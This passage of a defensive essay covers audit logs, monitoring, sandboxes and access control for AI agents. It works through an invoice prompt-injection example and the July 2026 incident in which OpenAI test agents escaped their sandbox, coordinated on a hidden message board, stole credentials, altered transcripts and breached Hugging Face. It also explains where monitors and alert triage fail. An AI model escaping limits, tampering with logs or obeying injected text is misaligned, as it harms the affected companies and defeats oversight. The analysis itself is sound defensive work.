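Records are much more likely to deter users. A doctor who invents an emergency to get another practice's records risks their career. An employee could ask an agent to fetch a colleague's passwords and then blame the software, but a record of the employee's prompt would defeat that excuse. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "prescript" for a step that someone must complete before getting access. This discourages abuse by leaving room for human judgement about whether the access is necessary. For example, an agent's harness could ask the user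 for a written reason before the agent opens a payroll folder. Deterrence weakens when several people share an account, since each can claim that someone else wrote the prompt.

In the bookkeeper's case, the operator is the employer, which let the agent read a folder with passwords in it and send data to any web address. A log could discourage such carelessness if customers, courts or regulators could obtain it, though it adds little outside pressure if only the employer can read it. But a company that expects its logs to become evidence against it has a reason to record less.

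A developer can usually blame the customer's settings for a single incident. Chan and colleagues propose identifiers that would link an agent's actions to its user, its developers and the company that deploys it. An outside service that received the same harmful request from hundreds of customers' agents could then trace the requests to one product. The service could also refuse requests from agents without adequate security guarantees, which would put commercial pressure on the developer without court action. But a determined wrongdoer could run a downloadable model on private hardware and omit the identifier.

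### One checkpoint can both block and record

The fourth position is that one checkpoint can provide both kinds of control, prevention and visibility. A checkpoint that decides whether to allow a tool call already has many of the details an auditor needs, and saving them takes little extra work.

The idea is older than AI agents. In Lampson's diagram of access control, a guard stands between each request and the resource, and the guard's decisions go into an audit log. Nian and colleagues apply the idea to agents in replying to critics who consider blocking more important than auditing. They argue that someone still has to explain a blocked action, trace an allowed one and find out who overrode a refusal. They also point out that only a control that operates during the run can both stop an action and create protected evidence of it.

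A good objection to this is that separate tools often do the blocking and the recording, such as the messaging filter, which keeps no record, and an operating system's file audit, which can't block anything. When a checkpoint does both, its record matters most for the calls it should have blocked but allowed. If the bookkeeper's settings allow all web requests, the checkpoint will approve the message with the passwords and accurately record the approval.

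Blocking and recording actions at the same checkpoint also creates a shared weakness. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object. If an agent finds a route around the checkpoint, its action is neither blocked nor recorded, so the company still needs a record that is independent of the checkpoint.

One argument for treating visibility as a security measure is that logs help improve blocking over time. Lampson notes that people with too little access complain at once because they can't do their work, while too much access goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack. A log of allowed calls is one of the few ways to find an overly broad permission before an attacker does. Chan and colleagues similarly expect log analysis to reveal new kinds of behaviour that live monitoring should look for.

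This position is right that companies can both block and record. But it doesn't show that keeping a record reduces losses by itself. That still depends on whether someone uses the record to stop a harm, change a rule or punish a wrongdoer.

### A deleted database, a leaked password and a published secret

Three invented cases show how much depends on the kind of harm.

In the first, an agent deletes a company's customer database at two in the morning. The last backup is from midnight, on storage that the agent can't reach. The company permanently loses two hours of entries, and loses business while the database is down. Lampson observes that recovery helps a great deal when someone has damaged data or interrupted a service. The company may not need a log to discover the deletion, because its software will stop working. The log would mainly speed up the response by showing what the agent deleted,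 when, and whether it is likely to do the same to the restored copy. If the agent had instead changed a few hundred customer records, the company might not notice for weeks, and the log would matter for detection too.

Harm of this kind is manageable enough that some researchers have proposed letting people act first and checking afterwards. Povey calls this optimistic access control in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (1999). In his example, an employee with an urgent deadline finds the printer settings broken and can't reach the administrator. An ordinary system wouldn't let the employee repair them. Povey's prototype could allow the change, log it and save what an administrator would need to reverse it.

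Povey requires every permitted action to have a compensating action that returns the data to a valid state, and an append-only log with enough information to reconstruct the original action and reverse it. The approach also assumes that most users behave well and seldom need the extra access. The system still blocks actions that the administrator has classed as dangerous, and Povey prefers conventional controls for financial systems, where the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, found that gaps remained in later methods for granting exceptional access.

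Povey suggested letting an untrusted program change files as long as the system could detect and reverse the changes, an idea that fits AI agents well. An agent that edits code in a folder with saved versions meets this condition, but the bookkeeper's agent doesn't, because its outgoing message can't be reversed.

The second case is the leaked password. The company can't make the attacker forget it, but can cancel it. Most of the damage usually comes from what the attacker does with the password, so the harm is mostly gradual, as in the model. Detection depends heavily on records, since the password file looks the same after the theft as before. Of the three cases, this one best supports the second position, although an attacker's program that uses the password within seconds would move much of the loss into the first act.

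In the third case, an agent posts a manufacturer's secret formula on a public website. If the company notices within minutes, it may be able to take the page down before a competitor reads it. Once a competitor has copied the formula, the company can't undo the disclosure by canceling something or restoring a backup. The numbers are then similar to those for the mostly immediate harm, and a control that blocks even a few such posts is worth more than a faster alert.

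Lampson's ranking of detection, recovery and punishment above prevention works well for the deleted database but badly for the published formula. He accepts that recovery doesn't help with secrecy, and punishment would help only if there were someone to punish. The threat of punishment might deter an employee who planned to leak the formula through an agent, but it wouldn't stop an agent from publishing the formula by mistake.

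### When visibility protects

Visibility limits the damage from an incident when four conditions hold:

1. A record or a live monitor captures the harmful act, and the attacker can't erase or suppress the evidence.
2. A person or program recognises the act as harmful.
3. That person or program has the authority and the means to do something about it, such as stopping the agent, cancelling a password or restoring a backup.
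4. The response comes while there is still a substantial loss to prevent, either from the same incident or from a repetition of it.

Failures at each stage compound. Suppose the log captures 90% of harmful acts, someone recognises 70% of those, and 80% of the resulting responses take effect within an hour. The whole process then works in 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%, of cases. If the delay is 72 hours in the other cases, the average loss from the mostly gradual harm is about $46,000, well below $82,000 but far above the $11,000 that a reliable process would achieve. Improving the log from 90% to 100% would save about $4,000 per incident, while raising the recognition rate from 70% to 100% would save about $15,000.

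Deterrence requires that the potential wrongdoer know about the record before acting, understand that the act breaks a rule, and expect a penalty that is likely and large enough to outweigh the gain. An employee can meet all three conditions, but an agent that obeys a hidden instruction in an invoice at the very least doesn't understand that it is breaking a rule, so the company has to block the instruction or discover it quickly.

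## Do alerts lead to action in time?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour more than six weeks earlier. Hugging Face's alert system detected the intrusion, but the agents still spent about two and a half days inside its network. Both companies published detailed timelines, so this incident shows better than most what can go wrong between an alert and a response.

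The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the safeguards that its products use. It ran the agents in isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help.

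Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated through an improvised message board on OpenAI's network. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of what its staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI.

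### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives this sequence.

| Date | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | None reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
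| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | None reported | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 to 13 July | None reported at OpenAI while agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders began to stop the runs five and a half hours later |
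| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and blocked the test |

None of OpenAI's alerts linked its agents to Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected.

Credentials connected OpenAI's findings to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Before the break-in, the agents had found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, and once inside they collected many more. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders discovered some of these in an outside account where the agents kept files, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its response to the intrusion. It had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's internal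 service. Willison (2026) singles out this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. It is a good reason for companies to record which credentials they have replaced and why.

### Where OpenAI's response failed

OpenAI had problems at every stage, from recording what the agents did to stopping them.

**Recording** was the smallest of these problems. After the incident, OpenAI could search the reasoning and actions from millions of past runs, and it gave the outside investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts. However, many agents used the same credential for the internal service, so the account name in its log did not show which agent had acted. Agents also altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, although OpenAI found no attempt that had affected the logs its monitors used.

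Noticing problems was harder, because much of this material went unread at the time. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning had focused on agents that helped its staff write code. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had closely monitored only the "highest risk workloads", and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the model that escaped was never monitored. If so, OpenAI did not count a hacking test with its safeguards switched off among the highest risks, which is hard to defend. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

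Other companies had similar gaps. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. Meta has since described a case of its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

**Understanding** failed on 27 June. Responders correctly worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the message board and moving through the internal network, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. One plausible reason is that staff expect a hacking test to set off hacking alerts. But these agents were attacking OpenAI's own network instead of the practice target. A list of permitted targets, written before each test, would let a responder quickly check whether the agents were attacking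 something they shouldn't.

More seriously, the responders also missed that agents had gained administrator control of the internal service the day before the alert. Nobody found out until the service broke down under the agents' activity eight days later.

Escalation failed in early July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't yet know about the message board or why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and responders had traced it in June. The leaders therefore treated the incident as a compromised server. They removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaws they knew about and reported the main one to the software's maker. These repairs were sensible, but they didn't change the agents' inclination to look for a way out. Within about a day of the restart on 7 July, the agents had reached the internet again by another route.

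Anyone who read the three reports together would have seen that agents had repeatedly escaped their limits over six weeks. On 6 July, the rebuilt service also refused three attempts to reach outside addresses less than twelve hours after it came online. These refusals were a small warning that something was still trying to connect, but such warnings are easy to dismiss because the control worked.

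Responders took too long to stop the agents on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and they began to stop the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of a machine outside their test environment. The agents also created an administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning. Some of the agents had got in with a signing key, a secret that lets its holder create valid credentials. Other agents had stolen this key on 13 July, and it still worked because nobody had noticed the theft.

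OpenAI is now building a way to quickly halt every run of a given kind, so it apparently had none at the time. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with this family of models. They later found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had less trouble noticing its compromise. Its alert system uses a language model to triage the day's security events, separating those that need attention from those that don't. The system revealed the compromise by connecting several signals, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

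The failure came at the next stage. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, and *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the company admitted the alert was not rated critical. The on-call team therefore did not immediately get a page, an urgent call to whoever is on duty. Hugging Face said it lost valuable response time as a result.

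The break-in began on a Saturday, and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. The timing may be chance, but a company that lets agents run all weekend needs someone on duty who can stop them.

Hugging Face has since promised that a high-severity signal will page a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". This is an improvement, but it only helps if the system classifies the signal as high-severity, which it failed to do in July.

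Severity is hard to judge when an attacker tries many things. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an extract from a timeline of the attack, in which Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. That averages roughly 163 actions an hour, or about one cluster a minute. Most of the actions failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agent had made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. A system that rates alerts by the damage done would rate both the failures and the dry runs low. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's own explanation that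 thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked.

Alerts based on simple counts can help. The agents used one stolen key to register devices on Hugging Face's private network 181 times, often under new names. Each registration might look like a new laptop, but an alert on the number of registrations per key would probably have caught the activity early.

### Reconstructing 17,000 events in hours

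After Hugging Face learned of the intrusion, it ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacking agents had done. Its agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. A plain text search would have missed a lot because the attackers had split and encoded most of the credentials they stole.

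The first models that Hugging Face tried, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused a large part of the work. It involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the safety filters on hosted models could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone preparing one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

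OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A company can't count on getting such access during an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends testing any hosted model on real attack material before an incident and keeping a local model as a fallback.

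Hugging Face was also lucky with its evidence. It reconstructed the agents' actions from their own logs, which it retrieved from an outside machine they had used as a base, and matched them with its own records. An intruder who deleted those logs would have left investigators with much less evidence.

### Why most alarms are false

Staff cannot treat every alert as an emergency, because when harmful events are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. In *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. People tend to ignore the base rate, which is how common the harmful event is, when they interpret an alarm.

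Suppose a company's agents make one million tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 99% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 = about 10,000
- Chance that an alarm is real: 9.9 / (9.9 + 10,000) = about 0.1%

A responder would have to examine about a thousand alarms to find one harmful call. At five minutes each, a day's alarms would take 834 hours, or more than a hundred eight-hour shifts. Axelsson illustrates the same problem with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

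Even if the detector caught all 10 harmful calls, the chance that an alarm is real would still be about 0.1%. Reducing false alarms would raise that chance far more.

| Harmless calls wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on how much disruption each one causes. In Anthropic's test, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of real calls. At that rate, a million calls would produce about 4,000 wrongful blocks. That would be too many to handle if every block paged a person, but an agent can often work around a wrongly blocked call by doing the task another way.

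A detection rate is hard to use without a false-alarm rate. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI applied the automatic reviewer from its coding product to runs from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged in ordinary research runs.

### Grouping alerts by run

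Harmful calls often occur close together, and a company can use this pattern to eliminate many false alarms. Suppose the million calls come from 10,000 runs of 100 calls each, all 10 harmful calls are in one run, and false alarms occur at random.

| What a person reviews | False cases a day | Harmful run found? |
|---|---|---|
| Every alarm | About 10,000 alarms | Yes |
| Every run with at least one alarm | About 6,300 runs | Yes |
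| Every run with at least six alarms | About 5 runs | Yes, almost always |

Grouping achieves little without a threshold of several alarms, because a harmless run of 100 calls has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A run with 10 harmful calls easily reaches six alarms, but only about one in 1,900 harmless runs does.

These assumptions are generous. The attack in the invoice example makes only two harmful calls, so it would almost never reach six alarms. A rule about the sequence of calls, such as the one against outside requests after reading a confidential file, would work better for that attack. In practice, false alarms also tend to cluster, since a legitimate security test can set off dozens in one run.

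Grouping alerts by run would also have made the message board hard to spot, because it connected hundreds of runs that were supposed to be separate. In a single run, an agent's note might look like a stray file. Grouping the same events by the service they touched would have shown hundreds of agents writing to one place. A company with many agents needs to group alerts in several ways, at least by run, credential and shared service.

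### Triage by a second model

A language model can examine each alarm in context before it reaches a person. Suppose the model keeps 95% of the real alarms in the first example and dismisses 99% of the false ones. People would then receive about 9 real alarms and 100 false ones a day, so about one in twelve would be real. A small team can handle that workload.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If the second model flags the same harmless calls as the first detector, it will dismiss far fewer of them. Raw logs may also contain text written by an attacker, who could use a paragraph like the one in the invoice to tell a model reading them that the activity was authorised.

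Triage can also fail without anyone noticing, because people may never look at an alarm that the model has dismissed or rated low. Hugging Face's system managed the difficult part, connecting weak signals into one attack, but its rating still hurt the response. Companies should therefore have someone review a random sample of low-rated alarms, which also gives an estimate of how many real ones the model misses.

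### Response targets

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

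The timeline suggests that a response within an hour would have prevented some of the agents' actions but not others. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come by 13:03, well before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. At Hugging Face, the agents first obtained internal secrets at 04:38 on 11 July and posted working credentials to their message board 26 minutes later, so a response that took an hour would have been too late to prevent the posting. But the agents didn't run their first command on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07, which left plenty of time to replace the credentials and close the flaw.

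OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents set up their new message board on 8 July, more than two days before they got any data out of Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and the estimate doesn't cover what the team would have decided once paged. Responders received the 27 June alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

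The new rule helps with such decisions by stopping work when staff are unsure. But it might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the responders were sure the activity was real and judged it acceptable. OpenAI's plan to define in advance which behaviour requires escalation addresses this more directly. The plan covers attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between runs, so the message board alone would have been enough to require escalation in June, and probably in May.

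Whether staff can keep to these targets depends on the number of false alarms, which OpenAI has not published. A responder who needs the full 30 minutes for each page can handle at most 16 in an eight-hour shift. With many more than that, either the rule would pause a lot of harmless research or responders would learn to dismiss alarms quickly.

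## How do logs work with least privilege, sandboxes and approvals?

Least privilege, sandboxes and approvals can stop most harmful calls before anyone has to notice them, which helps because responders can handle only so many alerts. Logs show where each of these controls is too loose or too strict. Strict controls also make the log shorter and easier to interpret.

### Narrow access makes a log easier to read

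When part of an agent's log is missing, an auditor can use the agent's permission settings to work out the most it could have done in that time. Suppose the bookkeeper's account can open 200,000 files and contact any web address. If the agent shares that access and an hour of its log is missing, it could have read any of those files and sent them anywhere. If it could open only the 40 invoices and contact only the model provider, it could have read at most 40 files and sent them only to the provider. The auditor needs a history of the settings to establish this. The operating system or the tool also has to enforce them, because telling the model to stay in one folder doesn't prevent it from opening others.

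Narrow access also makes a refused call informative. If an agent with the bookkeeper's full access opens `passwords.txt`, the read succeeds and looks like any other in the log. An agent limited to invoices is refused, which rarely happens during legitimate invoice work. One refusal is still weak evidence of a problem, because agents guess at file names and retry commands in different forms. It is much more worrying when the agent then succeeds by another route, such as using a shell command to copy `passwords.txt` after the file reader refused to open it. A monitoring rule can look for a file that appears in both a refused call and a later successful one.

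The limit on an agent's access has to be narrow enough to block the harmful action. In the invoice example, the password file is in the same folder as the invoices, so permission to read the folder would allow the theft. The employer would have to limit the agent to a list of invoices or move the password file elsewhere.

### Removing unused permissions

Administrators often grant too much access at first because nobody knows exactly what an agent will need. The log later shows what access the agent used. If an agent has 12 tools and three months of records contain calls to only five, the administrator can remove the other seven without affecting any task in those records.

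Removing permissions that don't appear in the logs can take away tools that the agent needs only rarely. A 90-day log covers about a quarter of the year, so a rule that removes anything unused in that time has about a 75% chance of removing a tool needed on one day a year, such as an export for the annual accounts. Emergency permissions are used even less often, and losing one could make an emergency worse. It is safer to suspend an unused permission than to delete it, and to record who requested it so that the system can notify that person of any later refusal. For emergencies, a named person can hold the permission and lend it to the agent for an hour.

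An administrator can also make the opposite mistake and keep a permission just because the agent used it. Records of the invoice attack would show one read of `passwords.txt` and one message to an outside address. A program that generates permissions from past use would then allow both. Someone has to compare the log with the task to decide whether the agent needed each kind of call.

Trimming permissions also depends on how much detail the log has. Claude Code's default export omits file paths, so an administrator could use it to find and remove an unused tool, but not to work out which folder the file reader should be limited to.

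Even a short list of tools can leave an agent with broad access. In the scan of six open-source agent projects that Nian and colleagues cite, 64% of the 617 security findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. For example, a tool called `look_up_supplier` can probably read the payroll too if it passes on any database query the model writes. The administrator therefore has to restrict the arguments each tool accepts as well as the list of tools.

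### An identity for each agent

To trim one agent's permissions, an administrator first has to know which log entries belong to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on when an agent may act for a person, describes authority as passing through up to five layers: the person, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any subagents, and the tool or service that carries out the call. The organisation may forbid something the person asks for, or offer tools that the person has no right to use. In a well-designed system, each handover can narrow the authority but never widen it.

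In the invoice example, the bookkeeper is allowed to read all the finance files, the employer might let agents read only supplier folders, and the task needs only 40 invoices. The agent should be able to read only those 40 invoices, which all three limits allow. A subagent that extracts the total from one invoice needs only that file.

The record should then name both the agent and the person it acts for. The difference is clear in two versions of one entry:

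| Arrangement | Log entry |
|---|---|
| The agent uses the bookkeeper's account | The bookkeeper read `passwords.txt` |
| The agent has its own identity | Invoice agent, run 83, acting for the bookkeeper, read `passwords.txt` |

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 internet standard, calls the arrangement in the upper row impersonation and the other delegation. A delegated access token names the user as its main subject and the acting program in a separate `act` field. If that program passes the work to another, the field can also list the earlier programs, so a service that receives the call can log the whole chain.

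A shared account loses this information. If the bookkeeper and three agents all use one account, any of the four could have made each log entry. The account also needs every permission that any of them needs, and the log will show all of those permissions in use, so nobody can trim them. Cancelling the account stops all three agents and locks out the bookkeeper. During the July 2026 intrusion, many agents shared a credential, so OpenAI could not see in its service's log which of them had acted.

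When an agent with its own identity serves several people, the log should also name the user for each call, not just once at the start of a session. Nian and colleagues cite research in which material one user had given a shared agent carried over to another user's work without any attacker being involved.

Correct identities also don't prevent a prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a case of the confused deputy, a long-known security problem in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Whoever wrote the white paragraph had no permission to open `passwords.txt` but used an agent that had permission to open it, and every name in the log would still be accurate.

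One proposal is to check, at each call, who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the call came from. The read of `passwords.txt` passes the authority check because the bookkeeper is allowed to open the file, but it fails the content check because a supplier's document prompted it.

This is difficult because a harness usually can't identify which passage prompted the model to make a call. A cruder rule avoids the problem by blocking an agent from sending data to any new address for the rest of the run once it has read anything from outside the company. That would stop step 5, but it would also block legitimate replies to new suppliers, so some companies would need to let a person make exceptions.

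### A checkpoint that decides and records

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should decide on permission at each tool call instead of granting a broad credential when the agent starts. A checkpoint between the agent and its tools can do this and write the record at the same time:

1. The harness sends the proposed call to the checkpoint before running it.
2. The checkpoint looks up the agent, the user and the rules that apply.
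3. It writes its decision to the log.
4. It then allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person.
5. If the call runs, the checkpoint adds the result.

The checkpoint writes its decision first, so a crash during step 4 leaves an approved call with no result in the log. An investigator then knows to check whether the call ran.

Aegis, the program that signs its records of tool calls, is a checkpoint of this kind. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments, including text inside nested structures, scans it for signs of risk and applies the company's rules. It works with 14 agent frameworks. Nian and colleagues report these test results:

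| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 selected attacks, including injections and attempts to send data out | All 48 blocked before they had any effect |
| 500 harmless calls | 1.2% wrongly flagged, or six calls |
| Delay over 1,000 calls in a row | Median 8.3 milliseconds; 99% took no more than 23.1 |

The delay is the most convincing of these results because it is easy to measure. The perfect score on attacks is much less informative. A checkpoint that misses 6% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 48, so the test can't rule out a miss rate that high. This calculation also assumes that the 48 were a random sample of real attacks, but the researchers selected them, so the set leaves out any attacks they didn't think of.

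An attacker who knew the rules could also adapt to them. A scan of the arguments might detect a password in plain text but miss it if the agent had encoded it or split it between two messages. And a test that only sends calls to the checkpoint can't measure how often an agent would bypass the checkpoint.

False alarms are rare for a single call but add up over a run. The bookkeeper's agent makes 41 harmless calls, counting the folder listing. If each has a 1.2% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 39% of such runs would have at least one. If an employer sent all of these alarms to people for approval, they would soon approve them from habit. The real rate for invoice work could be higher or lower, because the 500 test calls mixed database queries, file reads, web service requests and text processing.

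Nian and colleagues conclude from these results that it is practical for companies to check and record calls before they run, but they say that one such layer doesn't solve agent safety.

A checkpoint that judges each call separately may also allow an agent to look up 50,000 customer records one at a time, although nobody would have allowed it to copy the whole database. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit this kind of accumulation among the main unsolved problems. The checkpoint can handle simple cases by counting the agent's earlier calls in its own log and holding the next one after, say, a hundred records. It is much harder to recognise that three different, harmless-looking facts are sensitive in combination.

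### Sandboxes and outgoing traffic

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which programs can reach only the files and network addresses made available to them. It also restricts actions inside a script, which a checkpoint for tool calls doesn't detect. In the version of the invoice attack with `summarise.sh`, the script can't read a password file if the sandbox contains only copies of the 40 invoices. If the sandbox also blocks outgoing traffic, the message fails whichever program sends it, and a log at the boundary records the attempt and the destination address.

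The boundary log is short because a good sandbox has few exits. To adjust the sandbox, an administrator can review a few weeks of recorded connections and draw up a first list of permitted addresses. After that, a successful connection to any other address means the sandbox has a hole. OpenAI's agents reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to have no access, so an administrator should check the log instead of assuming the sandbox works as designed.

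Tool servers need sandboxing too. Surapani and colleagues cite research that found MCP servers often have broad access to their host computer. An agent in a tight sandbox can still do damage through a file server that runs outside it.

Stolen data can also leave through a permitted address. If the company allows a file-sharing site, an attacker can inject an instruction to upload the passwords to the attacker's own account there. An alarm for large uploads wouldn't help, because the password file is only 212 bytes. The company would have to restrict uploads to its own account on that site.

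Many sandboxes are deleted after each run, which removes anything harmful inside but also removes the local log. A sandbox should therefore send its records to outside storage while the agent works, especially since runs that crash are often the ones worth investigating.

### Human approval

A person has to decide on calls that are too unusual for a fixed rule. People approve nearly every prompt they receive, so a company should ask rarely, and it can use the log to help choose when. Suppose six months of records show that users approved all 4,000 requests to read an invoice but refused 9 of 30 requests to contact a new address. The prompts about new addresses are clearly worth keeping. The company could probably replace the invoice prompts with a rule, but someone should check a sample of the approvals first, because 4,000 in a row might also mean that nobody was reading the prompts.

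A log can make the approval prompt more informative. At step 5, the prompt could show the bookkeeper that no earlier run had contacted this address and that the outgoing text matched the contents of `passwords.txt`, and few people would approve the request after seeing that.

An approval adds to the log the name of the person who accepted responsibility for the call. The record must tie the approval to the exact call, or an agent could get approval for one message and send another. The checkpoint can store a hash of the arguments the person saw, compare it with a hash of the arguments just before the call runs, and ask for approval again if they differ.

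### Decoy files and keys

A decoy is a file or credential that no legitimate task needs, so any use of it is suspicious. Decoys largely avoid the problem of false alarms outnumbering real ones when attacks are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day and one of them is an attack. If the attack has a 50% chance of touching a decoy and a legitimate run has a 1 in 10,000 chance, about one alarm in three is real, compared with about one in a thousand for the detector in the earlier example.

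A fake password works better as a decoy inside the real password file than in a separate file among the invoices. An agent that has to summarise the invoice folder might reasonably open everything in it and set off a false alarm. Reading the fake password in the real file does nothing, but any attempt to log in with it raises an alarm at the service where the attacker tries it. That alarm doesn't depend on the harness, the bookkeeper's computer or the agent's log, so it still works if the agent has disabled all of them.

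The alarm may come late. If an attacker tries the stolen passwords in random order, they will try an average of n / (d + 1) real ones before the first decoy, where n is the number of real passwords and d is the number of decoys. With nine real passwords, that average is 4.5 for one decoy and 2.25 for three. An attacker who wants only the bank password may never try a decoy.

An alarm shows that somebody has the password but not how they got it. The log can help trace this if each copy of the password file contains a different decoy. The decoy that the attacker tries identifies the copy, and the log shows which run read that copy.

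### Stop controls and backups

A stop control halts an agent during its work. If it stops only the model, scripts that the agent started will keep running, and its subagents may too, so the control should also end those programs and suspend the agent's access. The log provides the list of what to stop, as long as it records which program started which. It also shows whether the stop worked, because any later entry from that agent means that something is still running. The agent must not be able to switch the control off, and several people should know how to use it.

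Stopping an agent also causes problems. If someone halts it halfway through a batch of payments, some suppliers have been paid and others have not. The bookkeeper can use the log to see where to resume, which makes people less reluctant to stop an agent in the first place.

Backups can restore changed or deleted files. Suppose an agent has been altering bank details in supplier records since Tuesday afternoon, and someone notices on Friday. Restoring Monday night's backup would remove the false details, but also three days of everyone else's work. With a log of which records the agent changed, the company can restore only those. Without the log, it may not know that Monday's backup is the right one. The agent must have no access to the backups, or a mistake that destroys the files could destroy the copies too.

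### The invoice attack, layer by layer

| Layer | What it does in the invoice example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Access to invoices only | Prevents the read at step 4, and the refusal reveals the attempt | The permission covers the whole folder |
| Checkpoint | Prevents either call if a rule forbids it, and records both | The rules allow all web requests |
| Sandbox with no outgoing traffic | Prevents the message at step 5, even from a script | A permitted site accepts the upload |
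| Approval | Prevents step 5 if the bookkeeper reads the prompt | The bookkeeper approves from habit |
| Log and alert | Reveal the read and the message | Nobody looks until the attacker has used the passwords |
| Decoy password | Reveals the theft when the attacker tries it | The attacker never does |
| Stop control | Limits further harm by the agent | The message has already gone |
| Backup | Repairs nothing, because no file changed | It doesn't apply to stolen data |
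| Cancelling the passwords | Repairs the loss of secrecy | The attacker acts first |

None of these layers stops the white paragraph from reaching the model, though a scan of incoming files might. The easiest protection is to move `passwords.txt` out of the folder and block outgoing traffic. The agent can summarise invoices without the file or the traffic, and these measures don't depend on anyone being alert at 10:14.

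### When layers fail together

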